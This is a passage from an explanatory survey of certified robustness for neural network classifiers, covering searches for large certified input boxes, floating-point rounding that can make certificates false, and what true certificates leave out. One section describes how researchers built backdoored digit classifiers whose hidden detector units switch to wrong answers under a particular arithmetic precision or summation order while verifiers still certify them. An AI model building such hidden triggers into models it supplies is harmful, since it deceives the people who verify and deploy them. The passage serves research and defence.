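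For networks with two inputs, a grid search can find the best box. The average diameter of MaRVeL's boxes was 93% of the best possible, compared with at most 26% for two earlier methods that optimised boxes through linear relaxations. On images and malware data, MaRVeL's boxes were on average 5.1 times as wide as those of the earlier methods, and MaRVeL took 19.9 times as long. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen attribute most of the extra time to MaRVeL's more accurate verifier.

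With an incomplete verifier, extending one side of the box can make the proof fail even when the true minimum margin doesn't change. Suppose that in the toy network x1 goes up to 0.3 and x2 ranges over [−0.3, 0.3]. Back-substitution certifies this box only if the lower end of x1 is above −0.9. Lowering that end widens the ReLUs' input intervals and raises their upper lines, although the true minimum margin stays at 0.4.

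*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) instead looks for boxes in which every input is misclassified, and shrinks a box that is too large until the verifier accepts it. The remaining error falls exponentially with the number of steps, assuming that shrinking a box always improves the bound. DeepPoly and most other practical methods sometimes violate this assumption, but it held in most of the cases tested.

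### Why the largest box is hard to find

The boxes that contain a given input form a lattice, ordered by which box lies inside which, with the input alone at the bottom and the set of all possible inputs at the top. If a pixel has the value 120, 121 × 136 = 16,456 intervals contain it, so an image with 3,072 such values has about 10^12,950 boxes, of which at most 256 are cubes centred on the image.

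In *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal*, Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) search this lattice by repeatedly changing a box and sending it to a verifier. They distinguish two kinds of certificate. A sound box is a safe box, inside which the answer never changes. A "complete" box contains every input with the original answer. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete verifiers.

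For the toy network with inputs between −1 and 1, the smallest complete box is [−1, 1/2] × [−1, 1]. Every sound box lies inside it, so no certificate can cover a point with x1 above 1/2.

The smallest complete box is relatively easy to find, because the overlap of two complete boxes is also complete and the search can handle each side separately. To test a possible side, we use the verifier to check whether any input beyond it still has the original answer. However, the smallest box containing two sound boxes may not be sound. For example, the smallest box containing the sound boxes [−1, 1/2] × [−1/2, 1/2] and [−1, 0] × [−1, 1] includes the point (1/2, 1), where the margin is −1/2.

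Finding the largest sound box can take a number of verifier calls that grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose there are 20 features, each with either a narrow or a wide interval, and the only safe boxes are those with at most nine wide intervals and a single box with ten. There are 184,756 sets of ten features, and rejecting one doesn't help rule out the others, so finding the safe one may take 184,756 calls.

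Papamichail and colleagues proved strong intractability results for finding an optimal sound box. In a second paper, *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?*, Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) showed that finding the box with the largest volume remains intractable even if the verifier's computation is not counted. They therefore replaced volume with the apothem, the distance from the box's centre to its nearest side.

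| Goal | Number of verifier calls |
|---|---|
| Best centred cube | logarithmic |
| Smallest complete box | polynomial |
| Sound box with the best apothem | linear in the diameter of the input domain |
| Sound box with the largest volume | no efficient method based on verifier calls |

These counts leave out the work inside each call, which for an exact verifier means solving an NP-complete problem.

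Their system for computing these boxes is called ParallelepipedoNN. In a preliminary comparison on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the shortest edge of its boxes was at least twice as long as in existing work. The comparison favours ParallelepipedoNN, though, because most existing methods maximise volume rather than the shortest edge. A longer shortest edge also doesn't guarantee a larger certified radius. In the toy network, the safe box with a shortest edge of 1.33 leaves less room around the input than the cube, whose edges are all 1.

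### Regions that are not upright boxes

Liu and colleagues suggest rotating the box as a further step. In the toy network, the two ReLU inputs vary independently over a square tilted by 45 degrees, so IBP is exact for that square. The largest such square centred on the input that IBP can certify is the same diamond that the upright IBP boxes together cover.

Other methods stretch the certified region without using interval bounds. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes a majority vote, and uses the vote shares to certify a region around the input. If the noise is equal in every direction, the region is usually a ball. *ANCER* (2021) chooses a different amount of noise for each direction and each input to make the region as large as possible. Among methods that adapt to the input, it had the best ℓ1 and ℓ2 certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at the time.

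Some physical changes correspond to very uneven boxes. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) cites graffiti and a patch of sunlight on a traffic sign as examples. If the pixels under the patch can take any value and all the others stay fixed, each position of the patch gives one box, with full-width intervals for the pixels under the patch and zero-width intervals for the rest.

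A change in brightness moves all the pixels together, so the permitted images form a curve through the space of inputs. Enclosing that curve in a box adds many images that no brightness change could produce. In *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) divide the range of brightness into short steps and verify each one separately. Their system, VeeP, uses earlier successes and failures to predict how long the next step should be. With a limit of 90 minutes, it covered on average at least 96% of the largest certifiable range of brightness, contrast or colour changes in 29 minutes, while steps of equal length covered 73% in 62 minutes.

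## Can an issued certificate mislead?

A certificate can be false even if the method behind it is sound, because the soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers round their results. A true certificate can also mislead people who think it proves more than it does.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. A 32-bit number has 24 of them, or about seven decimal digits. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. The relative error is normally at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

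The error can become large compared with the answer when big numbers cancel. Suppose the toy network's last layer also adds 8,388,608 (which is 2^23) and subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, and linear bounds still certify ε = 0.3. At the permitted input (0.3, 0), both hidden units equal 0.3, so the exact margin is 0.4. But between 2^23 and 2^24 the 32-bit format has only whole numbers, so the computed margin depends on the order of the sum:

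- 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 8,388,608 − 8,388,608 gives 0, because 8,388,608.4 rounds down to 8,388,608
- 1 + 8,388,608 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 8,388,608 gives 1, because 8,388,608.7 rounds up to 8,388,609 after each subtraction of 0.3

If the computer subtracts the hidden units before it adds the constant, the two classes tie and the certificate is false.

### Outward rounding, and where it fails

Interval bounds can account for rounding if the program always rounds lower ends down and upper ends up. If an exact result lies between l and u, its rounded value can't be below l rounded down or above u rounded up. By induction over the operations, the final interval then contains both the exact margin and the margin the network computes.

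In the toy network with the added constant, if ε = 0.2 and the hidden units are subtracted first, the IBP interval for the margin is [0.2, 1] before the constant is added. Adding the constant and rounding outwards gives [8,388,608, 8,388,609], and subtracting it again gives [0, 1]. The lower bound is now 0 instead of 0.2, so IBP no longer certifies the network.

Outward rounding works only if the bounds are computed in the same order and precision as the network. Suppose the bound calculation adds 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Every step is exact, so outward rounding doesn't widen the interval, which is [2, 2]. If the network starts with 2^24 instead, adding 1 gives a number that 32-bit floating point can't store, so it rounds back to 2^24. The same happens with the other 1, and the network's result is 0, outside the interval.

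Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that this problem is general. If a computer may add numbers in any order, then for every rounding mode there is a sum whose bounds, when calculated in some order, miss a result the computer could produce. Adding in the order that produces the lowest result would give a valid lower bound, but they suspect that finding this order is NP-hard.

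The order of additions varies in practice. Graphics processors split long sums among parallel threads, and the split can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. *TAO* (2025) adds that some systems fuse several operations into one and that scheduling can change the results from run to run.

### Backdoors that verifiers miss

Szász and colleagues used these differences to build an attack. They took a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy and added small detector units. Each unit adds constants whose computed sum depends on the precision or the order of the additions. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. When a unit detects the chosen precision or order, it makes the network give wrong answers, and accuracy drops to 0.11%.

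They ran the networks with order detectors in eight environments, which differed in software library (one of two), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). They then tested eight verifiers (including MIPVerify, β-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ) in ten configurations on these networks, with 100 test images each. A verifier passed if it refused to certify any image.

| What the detector responds to | Environments that triggered it (of 8) | Configurations that failed (of 10) |
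|---|---|---|
| Order, easiest for verifiers | 5 | 0 |
| Order, harder | 1 | 6 |
| Order, hardest | 0 | 10 |
| Precision | triggered at the chosen precision | 10 |

With the easiest order detector, the network run in PyTorch on a graphics processor classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. The four configurations that passed the harder test were those of DeepPoly, DeepZ and their refinements. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the intervals happened to be wide enough.

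The attack requires control over the weights, and no tested environment triggered the hardest detector. So the experiment is a reason not to trust a certificate for a network from an untrusted supplier. It doesn't show how often certificates fail for networks nobody has tampered with.

### How large are the errors?

Rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually tiny, so researchers have had to look for false certificates among inputs that a verifier can barely certify. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, dimmed images until the complete verifier MIPVerify could only just certify them. They then searched for adversarial examples in five implementations of the same convolution. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of them with the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors.

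Loose bounds gave some protection against false certificates. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones. IBP's looseness should usually help in the same way, because its certified radius normally falls short of the true one by far more than the rounding error. But looseness doesn't always prevent false certificates, since Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN issued one.

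Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation can also make a certificate wrong. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples just inside the computed radius of unaltered test images. For a linear classifier, the Euclidean radius has an exact formula, |w·x + b| divided by the length of w, but rounding can make the computed value too large. The search succeeded on about half of random linear classifiers with many inputs. For an ordinary digit-recognition network, a mixed-integer solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images as robust at the distance of a known adversarial example.

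These rates count an attack as successful if its size, itself computed in floating point, is within the certified radius, so some of these attacks may have been slightly too large. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on the size, the rate for random linear classifiers fell to about 5%. They did not run this stricter test on neural networks. The error in the radius depends on the data and the model, and it reached about 1,000 in one constructed linear classifier, so subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't a safe fix. Calculating the radius with outward rounding reduced the success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

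Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the radii at which rounding refutes real certificates. The certifier was formally verified and used exact arithmetic, so only the network's own rounding could cause an error. For three image classifiers, a search found counterexamples at these Euclidean radii:

| Number format of the network | Radii of the counterexamples |
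|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The usual radii for these classifiers are 0.141 to 0.3. These are at least 70,000 times the largest 32-bit value, but only about 16 times the largest 16-bit value. At these radii, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificate for the 32-bit networks.

The result changed when Murray altered the weights. He added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled it in the output layer, which lowered accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, and the search refuted 24 of them. In similarly altered networks, it refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for clothing images and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10 images.

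Rounding error therefore matters mainly for 16-bit networks, for inputs at the edge of a certified region, and for networks whose weights are badly scaled or come from someone untrustworthy.

### Certificates that allow for the network's rounding

Murray's own certifier subtracts the possible rounding error from the margin. It certifies an input x if, for every rival class,

computed margin at x − Lε − E(x) − E(ball) > 0

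Here L is the most that the exact margin can change per unit of Euclidean distance, E(x) bounds the rounding error at x, and E(ball) bounds it at every permitted input. Both error bounds build on a classical result. For a sum of n products, added in any order, the relative part of the error is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers. For 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24, the bound is about 8, so the interval is roughly [−6, 10], which contains both 0 and 2.

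The price is a lower certified accuracy. Comparing the network's 32-bit values with a 64-bit run before deployment tightens the error bounds and recovers some of the loss:

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

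DeepPoly can also account for rounding, but it adds an error for each product, and these errors compound through the layers. On the CIFAR-10 network, its certified accuracy dropped from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though Murray included less than the full rounding error. Neither method certified anything for 16-bit networks.

Murray's theory assumes that the hardware rounds each operation separately, which excludes fused operations and specialised kernels. One way to check the actual program is to translate the network into code and run a general software verifier on it. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the verifier ESBMC gave correct verdicts on 162 of 912 such problems and no wrong ones, while CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) starts with programs for graphics processors and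 checks them against a formal specification, using floating-point values instead of real numbers.

Another option, suggested by Jia and Rinard, is to restrict the network's weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the error, regardless of the order of operations.

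### What a true certificate leaves out

Even without rounding problems, a certificate shows only that the network gives the same answer throughout a region, not that the answer is right. In Murray's CIFAR-10 results, assuming exact arithmetic, the certifier approved 46.1% of the test images, but only 36.0% were both certified and correctly classified. So about 22% of the certificates were for wrong answers. Certified accuracy can exclude these because the test images have labels. In use, nobody knows the correct label, so nobody can tell from a certificate whether the answer is right.

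An attacker can produce such certificates on purpose by moving the input outside the permitted region. In the toy network, moving the input from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the answer to the rival class. IBP certifies this new answer up to a radius of 0.75, three times the certified radius at (0, 0).

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) did this with images in *Breaking certified defenses*. Their attack makes large but smooth changes to an image, mostly lightening or darkening parts of it, to produce a wrong label with a strong certificate. They tested it on CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP. For the eight larger networks at ε = 8/255, an average of 33% of the attacked images received a wrong label and a certificate, while only 29% of the unaltered images received the right label and a certificate. (Their figures for ε = 2/255 are inconsistent, about 15% in the text and 50% in the table.)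 Ghiasi and colleagues point out that all these certificates are true.

A certified region can also be so large that it includes images whose correct answer is different. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4, a change that can turn one digit into another. When they edited images by hand within that limit, people saw a different digit in 88% of them. The classifier kept its original answer, as certified, so it agreed with people on only 12%. With automated edits, it agreed on 60%.

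Certified accuracy is also a poor guide to how a network will do on inputs unlike the test images. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is only about one percentage point for images from the same source. Certified accuracy may be very different for pictures taken with another camera or in different weather, and the certificates for the test images don't cover those pictures.

### Does certified robustness amount to security?

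Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. Their main objection is that a certificate rules out adversarial examples near an input but doesn't show whether the input is itself adversarial. They also write that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that calling robustness "guaranteed" can create security risks because of what it leads users to expect. The complaint about criteria fits the results of certified training, where the best method depends on ε and on how much clean accuracy someone would give up.

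Publishing certificates may help an attacker. An attacker who sees a certificate of radius r knows that every adversarial example is more than r away and can skip everything closer. The certificate-based attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) found the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change to the input by more than 10%.

A defender doesn't always need to know whether an input has been altered. Suppose a system receives an image and certifies its answer at radius ε. If an attacker changed the original by at most ε, the original lies inside the certified region, so the network would have given it the same answer. Likewise, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's accuracy on the test images under any attack limited to ε, including attacks not yet invented.

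This reply works only if the attacker cannot make changes larger than ε. When a sensor has a known maximum error, physical limits may keep changes within ε, and the certificate then covers the real threat. But a stranger uploading a picture can alter it by more than ε, so the objection by Cullen and colleagues still applies there.
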